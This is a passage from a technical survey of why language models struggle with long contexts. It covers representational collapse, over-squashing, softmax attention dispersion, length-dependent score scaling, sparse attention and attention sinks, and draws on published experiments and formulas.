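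An experiment by Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) in *Who Asks, Who Answers* helps explain why so few attention layers are enough. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with 24 recurrent and 8 attention layers, a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. When they stopped the model after a given layer and read out its answer, it guessed at random until they included the twentieth layer, an attention layer. Adding more recurrent layers before that point did not help.

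The three recurrent layers just before that attention layer built the query for the lookup. Zeng and colleagues took these layers' output at the last position of a prompt about one word and inserted it into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. The recurrent layers therefore had to keep track of which word the question was about, while the attention layer found that word's partner in the cache. The three earliest recurrent layers were also essential, since accuracy fell to 1% without them.

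With this division of labor, a hybrid's fixed-size state does not need to hold the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from training experiments that recurrent layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts, but that recall from more than a few hundred tokens back needs attention. It argues that recurrent layers learn long-range recall so much more slowly than attention does that even far longer training would probably not let them replace attention over very long inputs. Because this argument is about speed of learning, it does not necessarily contradict Lindqvist and Orvieto, who trained layers to recall thousands of pairs.

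### Why the bound does not cover transformers

In a transformer with a full KV cache, $B$ grows with every token, and so does the limit on recall. Even in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid, the attention layers add 16,384 numbers to the cache per token, as many as a 128 × 128 state holds. By the formula above, each token raises the limit by another 20,000 pairs, though it can add at most one new value.

Some newer designs discard most of the cache and still do well. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu et al., 2026) keeps the final-layer vectors of one token in eight and loads only those that seem relevant to the current input. Its adapted version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 5.77% higher on five memory benchmarks than the original model with its full context. The further training involved in the adaptation may account for part of the gain, but a shortage of storage is very unlikely to have limited the original model.

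The copying experiment is a more direct example. After fine-tuning, Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer copied passages of up to 4,096 tokens perfectly. At 8,192 tokens its accuracy was 3%, even though every token of the passage was still in the cache. DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size state, still had 62% accuracy at 16,384 tokens. If compression causes losses in an ordinary transformer, the compression must happen after the cache, in the single vector from which the model predicts the next token.

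## Compression into a single vector in transformers

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues described two ways a transformer can lose information in its final vector, which it uses to predict the next token. Two different inputs can produce almost the same final vector, which they called representational collapse, or a particular input token can stop affecting the final vector, which is known as over-squashing.

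### Representational collapse

The collapse theorem compares an input of $n$ tokens with the same input plus a second copy of its last token. As the text before the last token grows, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and large enough $n$,

$$\lVert v_n^{(L)} - v_{n+1}^{*(L)} \rVert_1 < \varepsilon ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $v$ belongs to the shorter input and $v^*$ to the longer one.

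Both inputs end in the same token, so their last positions start with the same vector, and only attention can make them differ. When attention scores are bounded, one extra token among $n$ hardly changes the attention weights. The outputs of the first layer therefore converge as $n$ grows, and so do those of each later layer in turn.

Suppose a head attends equally to all $n$ tokens, and that the last token has value 1 and the others 0. The output is $1/n$, or $2/(n+1)$ if a second copy of the last token is added. These outputs are 0.0100 and 0.0198 for 100 tokens, and 0.0010 and 0.0020 for 1,000. They are never exactly equal, but models often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If the head adds its output to a residual stream of 1, the two sums remain different at 100 tokens but both round to exactly 1 at 1,000. Coarser formats,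 which make models cheaper to run, would make the sums equal at shorter lengths.

The theorem assumes that token vectors are bounded and that positional information fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding does not generally meet the second condition, and they rely on experiments instead. In an untrained one-layer model with random queries and keys, the vectors converged with rotary encoding and with three alternatives. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot predict the length at which a real model fails.

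In one experiment, Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, had to count the ones in a string. Adding another one changed the model's final-layer vector less as the string grew. For strings made up entirely of ones, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. For random digits, it shrank more slowly. Simple averaging suggests why repetition is worse. Adding a one to a mixed string of $n$ digits changes the proportion of ones by roughly $1/n$, but in a string of only ones the proportion stays at 100%. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

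A related experiment tested whether Gemini 1.5, which Google has since replaced, could name the last digit of a string of ones ending in a single zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and the question asked for the first digit, or when the string alternated between ones and zeros.

The theorem concerns inputs that end in a repeated token, so it does not quite cover this failure, where the zero appeared once and the question came after it. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, so the model could still retrieve the zero from its cache. Too little attention to one zero among hundreds of ones would explain the error at least as well.

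Collapse better fits the repeated-word test described earlier, in which models had to copy thousands of instances of "apple". Deep inside such a run, neighboring positions have nearly identical vectors, so the model has little information about how many copies remain.

### Over-squashing

In each layer, attention can carry information from a token to any later position, so an early token can reach the final vector by many routes. In a text of five tokens and a model with three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the last position. The last token has only one, which is to stay in place at every layer. The second theorem limits how strongly the final vector $y_n$ can respond to input token $i$:

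$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}\; \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}} .$$

Each term represents one route, and its size is the product of the attention weights along that route. The bar marks a rescaled weight, with 1 added where a token passes information to itself through the residual stream.

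Barbero and colleagues also show that, with the same attention pattern in every layer and suitable constants, the final vector of an infinitely deep model depends only on the first token. For three tokens and uniform attention, the final vector's sensitivities to the first, second and third tokens after ten layers are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. They treat this extreme case as degenerate and note that real models have many ways to avoid it.

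The derivation replaces layer normalization with constants and treats attention weights as independent of the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that the second simplification ignores queries and keys. This omission matters a lot for retrieval, where the content of the text determines which tokens get the weight.

The formula also gives only an upper limit on the model's sensitivity to a token, so a small value proves that the sensitivity is low, but a large value does not prove that it is high. The paper partly attributes models' greater ease in finding facts at the beginning of a text than in the middle to the larger number of routes from early tokens. Newer models have largely overcome their weakness in the middle, even though information in them still flows only forward, so training can evidently compensate.

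### Different vectors, same answer

A year later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs to a standard transformer produce different final vectors with probability one, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random parameters avoid with probability one. The proof rules out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different final vectors. It also shows that gradient descent does not move a model into the measure-zero set. It requires random initial parameters, smooth activation functions, a finite context window and exact arithmetic.

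The two theorems are compatible because a distance can shrink toward zero without reaching it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from ordinary text and code and found none with the same final vector. The closest pair was 0.62 apart in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 in Phi-4-mini. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rose with prompt length, then leveled off. These results are good evidence against a general collapse on ordinary text, but the comparison did not include long runs of one token, where Barbero and colleagues found the effect.

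To produce a correct answer, the difference between vectors must also be large enough, and in the right direction, to change the predicted token. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it uses the vectors at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from only the final vector to future work.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the 2024 collapse proof covers only a repeated last token, and proves a broader continuity result for models of this type. Early tokens make the proof difficult because few tokens share the attention weight near the start of a text, so changing the first token can change the next few vectors a lot.

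### Why models attend to the first token

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, which is usually a meaningless start marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this attention sink protects against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at all positions alike. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the start marker has a very small value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and leaves each position's vector nearly unchanged.

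The researchers changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further without the start marker. They also trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. The models developed almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens, but many with longer contexts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

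The training experiment is the strongest of these because only the context length varied. Removing the start marker can do more than increase mixing. In one of the small models, which had always seen the marker in training, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. None of the experiments measured whether sinks help a model find evidence in a long text.

The 2024 paper treats low sensitivity to a token as lost information, while the 2025 paper treats high sensitivity as harmful mixing. They can both be right, since a model should respond to the evidence and ignore the filler. But the formula treats evidence and filler the same way, so the amount of sensitivity alone doesn't show whether it is good or bad.

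### Attention patterns with the same output

In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) look for the bottleneck in the output of a single attention operation. A query assigns $N$ attention weights that sum to one, so $N-1$ of them can vary freely. The output has only $d$ numbers, so if $d < N-1$, some different sets of weights must produce exactly the same output.

If three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, the attention weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) both produce an output of 1. Later layers receive a 1 in both cases, and the weights cannot be recovered from it.

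Joshi and colleagues infer from this that preserving every attention pattern over a million tokens would require a width of about a million, and that dense attention, which gives weight to every token, is therefore unsuited to long inputs. The theorem is correct, but the inference is weak because later layers need the content that the weights selected, not the weights. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits.

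The theorem also applies to inputs much shorter than those on which models begin to fail. A head with 128-dimensional values meets its condition at 130 tokens, less than a page of text. The paper's experiments are a better argument for sparse attention, because large models lost little accuracy in them when they attended to only a fraction of the context.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tests how much text a vector can hold by training a single input vector until an unmodified language model reproduces a chosen text from it. The longest text reproduced this way had 1,568 tokens. In theory, a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could encode about 1,931 tokens.

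However, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that vectors of this kind can reproduce their text perfectly and still fail to preserve the model's performance on other tasks. Both papers study input vectors that researchers optimized to store text, so they show how much a vector can contain, but not how much a model puts into its final vector while reading.

### What the capacity theorems prove

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, study prompts made of trained vectors instead of words. A prompt of $m_p$ vectors has to make the model produce $k$ chosen outputs for $k$ inputs of $m$ tokens each. The theorem assumes that all vectors have length at most $r$ and that a change in the prompt changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. If each output may be off by $\varepsilon$, most sets of outputs are out of reach once

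$$k > \frac{m_p}{m} \cdot \frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)} .$$

The proof is a counting argument. Only a limited number of prompts differ enough to have different effects, and the possible sets of outputs soon outnumber them.

The paper presents its results as the first formal proof that transformers get worse with long contexts, but the limit it proves grows in proportion to the prompt. Such a limit does not prevent a model from reading a long text, since a text twice as long holds only about twice as many facts. The theorem also requires the model to produce arbitrary outputs for all $k$ inputs, which is far more than answering one question.

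Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply a similar argument to the texts a model can write. If the model cannot distinguish numbers less than $\varepsilon$ apart, each coordinate has at most $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$ levels. A prompt of $m$ vectors of width $d$ can then lead to at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

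different texts. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so beyond a length proportional to $m$, no prompt of that size can produce most of them.

To test this, prompts of one to five vectors were trained to reproduce given texts. The longest text that a model could usually reproduce did grow in proportion to the number of vectors, but the simplest form of the bound was about 8 to 20 times too high.

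A second theorem in the 2026 paper sets a limit for prompts of any length, and the researchers use it to explain why models fail at copying. They fine-tuned models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then fell abruptly at a length that varied by model. But even for a width of 500 and an $r$ no larger than $\varepsilon$, the theoretical limit exceeds $10^{200}$ tokens, so it cannot explain a failure within an ordinary context window. Limited training on long strings is a more likely cause, since the fine-tuned transformer in the previous section copied 4,096 tokens perfectly.

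Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derive a bound for a single attention layer. The number of bits it can read grows at most in proportion to

$$H \cdot \log_2 N \cdot \sqrt{d_h} ,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $N$ the context length and $d_h$ the width of a head. The proof assumes that value vectors at different positions are nearly uncorrelated, and it leaves out the feed-forward parts and the residual stream.

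With rough guesses for the size of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the formula gives a total capacity of 18,425 bits. Tracking the order of 16 objects takes only 44.3 bits, so Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity does not limit the model on such tasks.

### Where a single vector should be too narrow

The final vector should matter most for tasks such as counting. Counting is difficult because attention computes averages, and to tell 500 ones from 501 in a text of 1,000 tokens, an average has to be accurate to about one part in a thousand. The vector has enough bits to store the count, since any number up to a million fits in 20 bits.

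Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer cannot count if it has no positional encoding and every token can attend to every other. It cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", because half the digits in each are ones. Real models do have positional information, but Gemini 1.5 still counted badly. When asked to add up or count about 100 or more ones, it most often answered 100, as if it were estimating instead of counting.

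Adding up figures from many records, or noticing that a passage is missing, makes similar demands on the model. These tasks are harder when the question comes at the end of the input. Computation at earlier positions cannot depend on which figures the question asks for, so most of the question-specific work has to happen at the few positions after the question.

State tracking, such as following objects through a series of swaps, is also difficult because each step depends on the one before. A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token.

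Writing down intermediate results reduces both problems. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, with its own keys and values in the cache. To count 300 ones, a model can go through them in groups of ten and write a running total after each group. The next step needs only the latest total and ten more digits. Writing also removes small errors. If the final vector makes "40" only slightly more likely than "41", the model can still write exactly "40", and the next step starts from that number.

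Working step by step helps only partly, because the model still has to find the right group and the latest total in a growing text. Gemini 1.5 still counted less accurately as the strings grew, even when prompts told it to work step by step and some included worked examples in groups of five.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in puzzles about sorting objects by swapping neighbors. GPT-4o, when it reasoned in writing, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. A constant error rate of 2% per move would give about 82% at 10 moves, 55% at 30 and 36% at 50, so errors seem to become more frequent as the solution gets longer.

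Guo and colleagues suspect that attention spreads over more tokens as the model writes, but they estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors. Cutting the window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 made almost no difference, so a shortage of context does not explain the increase. Handing the search to an exact solver did help. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the 12 models they tested solved 76% to 94% with the solver and 17% to 42% without it.

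## Attention saturation and the limits of softmax

Guo and colleagues suspect that attention spreads out as a text grows, and the softmax formula gives a basis for this suspicion. The attention saturation explanation centers on this spreading.

### Two opposite meanings of saturation

Some papers use "saturation" for the opposite problem. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) use it for cases where one score is so high that its token gets nearly all the softmax weight. They trained small transformers to judge whether statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive" were true. The models did well on ordinary sequences, including long ones. But when a sequence contained a number far larger than any in training, such as 70, that number got almost all the attention, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive.

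According to Naim and colleagues, this happens once the highest score is about 4 above the rest, but that is true only of short sequences. By their formula, a token 4 above all the others gets 0.86 of the weight among 10 tokens, 0.58 among 40 and 0.22 among 200. The same gap in scores can therefore make softmax too sharp or too flat, depending on the number of tokens. Below, "attention saturation" means that the weights are too flat.

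### Why the weights must shrink

Veličković and colleagues have a short proof that softmax weights shrink as tokens are added. Suppose all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference $\delta = M - m$. The numerator of any attention weight is at most $e^M$. The denominator is a sum of $n$ terms, each at least $e^m$. Therefore

$$\alpha_i \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n} .$$

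Exchanging $m$ and $M$ gives a lower limit of $e^{-\delta}/n$. Every weight lies between these two limits, and both halve when the number of tokens doubles.

Transformers satisfy the condition because their vocabulary is finite, so the first layer receives vectors from a finite set. Attention averages vectors and the feed-forward parts are continuous functions, so vectors in later layers stay within a bounded region at any input length. Queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded too. Rotary encoding preserves these bounds because rotating a vector does not change its length.

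If $\delta$ is large enough, however, the shrinkage begins to matter only at lengths no model will ever reach.

### The margin a head needs

Suppose the evidence is a single token whose score exceeds each of the other $n-1$ scores by a margin $\Delta$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the evidence's exponential gives its attention weight:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}} .$$

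At $\Delta = 10$, the evidence gets about 0.96 of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 and 0.02 at a million. Each filler token gets less than 1/20,000 of the evidence's weight, but a million of them together get about 45 times as much weight as the evidence.

Solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha^*}{1-\alpha^*} .$$

To keep half the weight, the evidence needs a margin of 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million, so the margin only doubles while the text becomes a thousand times longer. Keeping 90% takes another 2.2 at any length. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves a version of this requirement for arbitrary scores: a token can have a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least $\ln((n-1)(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$.

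Evidence often consists of several tokens. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (Forde, 2026) gives the combined share of attention weight on $R$ evidence tokens as $R/(R + (n-R)e^{-\Delta})$. With a margin of $\Delta = 10$, eight evidence tokens together get 0.15 of the weight in a million-token text.

The other tokens also have unequal scores in practice. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SharpDraft*, derive an identity that covers this case. If $p$ is the combined weight of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and $C$ is the number of other tokens, then

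$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = F - \ln\frac{C}{k} ,$$

where $F$ compares the average exponential in the two groups. If $F$ stays the same, doubling the number of other tokens halves the odds $p/(1-p)$. But $F$ can change too, because new text may contain high-scoring tokens.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) considers competitors whose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ such scores is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, so the evidence must score at least about that far above the mean. With a million competitors and $\sigma = 1$, the evidence needs a margin of about 5.3 to match the highest competitor and 14.3 to match the combined attention weight of all of them.

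### Whether real scores are high enough

Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$, the difference between the highest and lowest score, while two of Google's 2024 models processed about 4,000 tokens of code. Across heads, $\delta$ averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.78, and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.74.

Even if every other token had the lowest score, a head with a $\delta$ of 5.69 could give one token at most 0.07 of the weight at 4,000 tokens. The sharpest head in Gemma 2B could give one token up to 0.72 of the weight at a million tokens, and the sharpest head in Gemma 7B has no practical limit. These are best cases, since most tokens score above the minimum. But retrieval needs only a few sharp heads, so the averages do not show that these models would fail.

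Many designs now normalize queries and keys before taking the dot product. The lengths of these vectors then depend mainly on learned multipliers called gains, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) explains. For a head of width 128 with all gains equal to 1, no score can exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. A token that matches the query perfectly would get 89% of the attention weight among 10,000 tokens with scores of 0, but only 8% among a million. Doubling the gains for both queries and keys would raise the maximum score to about 45, enough to give the matching token nearly all the weight even among a million. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained small models with normalized queries and keys, and some did not learn to retrieve by content. It concludes that the available range of scores was not the reason, even when the gains started at 1.

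The architecture therefore seems to allow large enough margins, but training may not produce them. At 1,000 tokens, raising the margin from 10 to 14 increases the evidence's weight only from 0.96 to 0.999, so a model trained on short texts gains almost nothing from the larger margin. At a million tokens, the same change would raise the weight from 0.02 to 0.55.

Models that reliably find a distinctive sentence among a million tokens must have large enough margins, or some way to avoid spreading softmax over every token. Saturation is more plausible for evidence that matches the question only loosely, because its margin is probably smaller.

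### Scaling scores with length

If the required margin grows with $\ln n$, the simplest remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that also grows with $\ln n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaces $e^{z_i}$ in softmax with $n^{s z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the score and $s$ is a number that each head learns. This is the same as multiplying every score by $s \ln n$. The evidence's weight becomes

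$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-s\Delta}} .$$

As $n$ grows, the weight approaches 1 if $\Delta$ is greater than $1/s$ and 0 if it is smaller. The table uses $s = 0.145$, which leaves the scores unchanged at 1,000 tokens and puts the threshold $1/s$ at 6.9.

| Tokens | Margin 10, ordinary softmax | Margin 10, scaled | Margin 5, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
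| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

Scaling therefore helps only evidence that already stands out. If a distractor has the highest score, scaling gives it even more of the weight.

Nakanishi found the formula by having a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate factor for each text length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. On texts about ten times as long as those in training, models trained with the new formula had lower prediction loss than a standard model and retrieved key information fairly accurately.

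For the long texts, Nakanishi slowed the rotary position encoding without retraining. This made the standard model worse even on short texts, so part of its disadvantage comes from the change in position encoding rather than from saturation. Switching to the new formula for the last eighth of training gave much of the benefit. Switching only after training helped less and hurt performance on short texts.

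Some widely used methods already include such a factor. *YaRN* (2023) extends a model's context window by a factor $r$ and multiplies the scores by $(0.1 \ln r + 1)^2$, a formula fitted to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. A 32-fold extension multiplies scores by about 1.8. This raises a margin of 10 to about 18, an increase of 8, when the extra tokens require an increase of only 3.5. Researchers have also applied log-length scaling to document retrieval, for instance in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026).

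Park and colleagues used scaling to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The more tokens the main model accepts, the faster it generates text. As the text grew, the draft models for Qwen3-8B gave less weight to their 32 highest-scoring tokens, and the speedup shrank.

Multiplying the draft model's queries by up to 1.65, depending on length, raised the average speedup from 1.49 to 2.68 times for one type of draft model, which had trained on inputs of at most 3,072 tokens. For another type, the speedup rose only from 2.58 to 2.73 times. The experiment suggests that dilution harms a small model beyond its training length, but it does not measure whether answers improve, because the main model checks every token.

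### Too little scaling and too much

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves what happens on either side of the threshold in a simplified attention layer. The layer uses the token vectors, scaled to length 1, as its queries, keys and values. Any two different tokens have the same dot product $\rho$, and the layer multiplies all scores by $\gamma \ln n$.

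Each token matches itself best, with a margin of $(1-\rho)\,\gamma \ln n$ over the others. By the margin formula, its weight on itself approaches 1 if $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1-\rho)$ and 0 if $\gamma$ is smaller. Without a residual connection, the similarity between tokens after the layer approaches

$$\rho' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma < \frac{1}{1-\rho}, \\[2pt] \frac{4\rho}{1+3\rho} & \text{if } \gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}, \\[2pt] \rho & \text{if } \gamma > \frac{1}{1-\rho}. \end{cases}$$

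If the similarity starts at 0.5, the threshold is $\gamma = 2$. When $\gamma$ is below the threshold, every token receives the average of all tokens, so they become identical. When $\gamma$ is above it, each token attends only to itself, so nothing changes. At the threshold, the similarity rises to 0.8. With a residual connection, the tokens do not merge completely, but they still become more alike when $\gamma$ is below the threshold.

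When similarities vary, an intermediate range of $\gamma$ can let each token attend to a small group of relevant tokens. Training gradients behave similarly to the outputs, in that attention contributes almost nothing to them when scaling is too weak.

In a trained model, queries and keys come from different matrices, so the best match for a token is usually another token. Sharp attention would copy information from that token, so the two would still interact. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how scaling should grow with length than for the danger of scaling too much.

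Even the growth rate depends on the scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the number $N_n(t)$ of tokens within a distance $t$ of the highest score, and show that the right factor grows like

$$\Lambda_n = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N_n(t)}{t} .$$

If all the other scores are a fixed distance below the highest one, the factor must grow as $\ln n$, as in Chen and colleagues' model. If the scores are random and normally distributed, the gap between the highest score and the average widens as $n$ grows, so $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is enough. If the other scores get closer to the highest as the text grows, the factor must grow faster than $\ln n$.

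Hayase and Karakida also tested different powers of $\ln n$. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts longer than its training texts best with a power between 2 and 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, the learned factors best fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. A single formula is therefore unlikely to suit every model or every head.

### Dispersion and other causes of failure

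When a model retrieves poorly from a growing set, its attention may have dispersed, or it may have ranked the tokens wrongly. Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head network to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 items and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, which is close to guessing. They then sharpened attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores, but accuracy rose only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

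In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) explains why sharpening helped so little. In his version of the same network, the scores for each class were off by 0.002 to 0.006 of the priority range. With 16 evenly spread items, the top two are usually far enough apart for this error not to matter. With 4,096 items, the gap is typically about 0.0002 of the range, much less than the error. Even at zero temperature, where all the weight goes to the highest score, this network was right only 36.3% of the time at 4,096 items.

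Mohsenvand's other experiments show dispersion more clearly. One network compared items directly but was trained with a soft count of the results. At 4,096 items, it was right 42% of the time. When he evaluated the same weights at zero temperature, accuracy was at least 99.96% in all ten training runs, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the errors came from the soft count.

He also set a network's weights by hand to play SET, a card game in which the network had to judge whether two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. With a temperature tuned for 8 table cards, the network began to make errors at 48 cards, and with one tuned for 32, it began to make them at 256. When he instead multiplied the scores by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, the network made no errors at up to 364 cards. Six trained networks averaged 72.0% accuracy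 at 364 cards, and multiplying their scores by 8 raised this to 99.7%.

Forde tested dispersion over much longer inputs. His model passes information through a few shared hubs, and a gate controls how much each token can send. He trained the model on texts of 128 tokens, and its task was to recall eight key-value pairs. With a softmax gate, accuracy fell from 98.31% at 128 tokens to 83.98% at 8,192 and 3.52% at 262,144. With a sparsemax gate, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, accuracy was still 97.40% at the longest length.

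Forde also reports that the relevant tokens received 99.2%, 67.3% and 6.6% of the gate's capacity at those three lengths. His formula with a constant margin of 7.7 gives 99.3%, 68% and 6.3%, so a fixed margin and a growing number of tokens account for nearly all of the decline. Forde acknowledges that a margin growing with the logarithm of the length might also have worked, but he did not test one. The result therefore shows that a fixed margin is not enough, but not that zero weights are necessary.

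### Replacing softmax with sparse weights

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. However many other tokens there are, the evidence gets all the weight if its margin is at least 1, and at least half if its margin is 0.5. The dispersion proof does not apply to sparsemax because added tokens can receive zero weight.

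*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) compares softmax with entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax, and with versions of both that scale attention scores by input length. The recall and copying tests used small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, and the needle test used 420-million-parameter language models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

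| Attention | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Copying, 4,096 tokens | Needle, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with log scaling | 90.6% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.0% | 95.3% | 86.6% | 97.4% |

Entmax without scaling did little better than softmax on the needle test and failed at copying. A longer text has a wider range of scores, so a fixed threshold can discard tokens the model needs. Scaling alone produced most of the improvement on the needle test, and allowing zero weights helped further once the model could adjust its scaling. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) similarly argues that any method of computing attention weights that ignores length can reliably select only a limited number of tokens.

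Another approach is to keep only the $k$ highest scores and apply softmax to those. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that such weights do not disperse, because the number of tokens sharing them stays fixed. But dispersion can return if several heads must share one selection, which the model makes by combining their softmax weights. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) lets the number of selected tokens vary. In one layer, the average number of relevant tokens above the threshold rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 as the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

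Sparse attention is less suitable when many tokens matter. Sparsemax and entmax did not consistently improve results in Naim and colleagues' tests, where a model had to consider every number in the sequence.

### What attention sinks do

An attention head must distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant, and that weight often goes to an attention sink. Qiu and colleagues found that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

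An attention sink with a near-zero value, like the one in Gemma 7B, reduces the contributions of evidence and filler by the same factor. If the sink takes half the weight, evidence and filler shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.2. The head's output is weaker, but the evidence stands out from the filler as much as before, at any input length. This counts against Rizwan and colleagues' argument that weight taken by a sink is lost reading capacity, and that losing half the weight hurts more at a million tokens than at 4,000.

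The margin formula implies that a sink should protect less against over-mixing as the input gets longer. A sink with a margin of 10 over the filler would absorb 96% of an idle head's weight at 1,000 tokens but only 2% at a million, unless its score also rose with length.

Removing the first token can do serious damage, but some of the heads with sinks may be expendable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of them are in highly redundant parts of the network. Sinks also matter less in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words over several passes and can attend in both directions. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the main sinks in these models reduces accuracy only slightly.

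Sinks that look alike can have different causes and functions. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, but sinks also occur in models that lack at least one of them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from those that help tokens share information.

A head may not need a sink if it has another way to switch off. One proposal adds a constant to the softmax denominator so all the weights can approach zero. Qiu and colleagues instead added a gate that can shrink the head's output. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. After they extended the context window, the model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with the gate and 31.7 without it.

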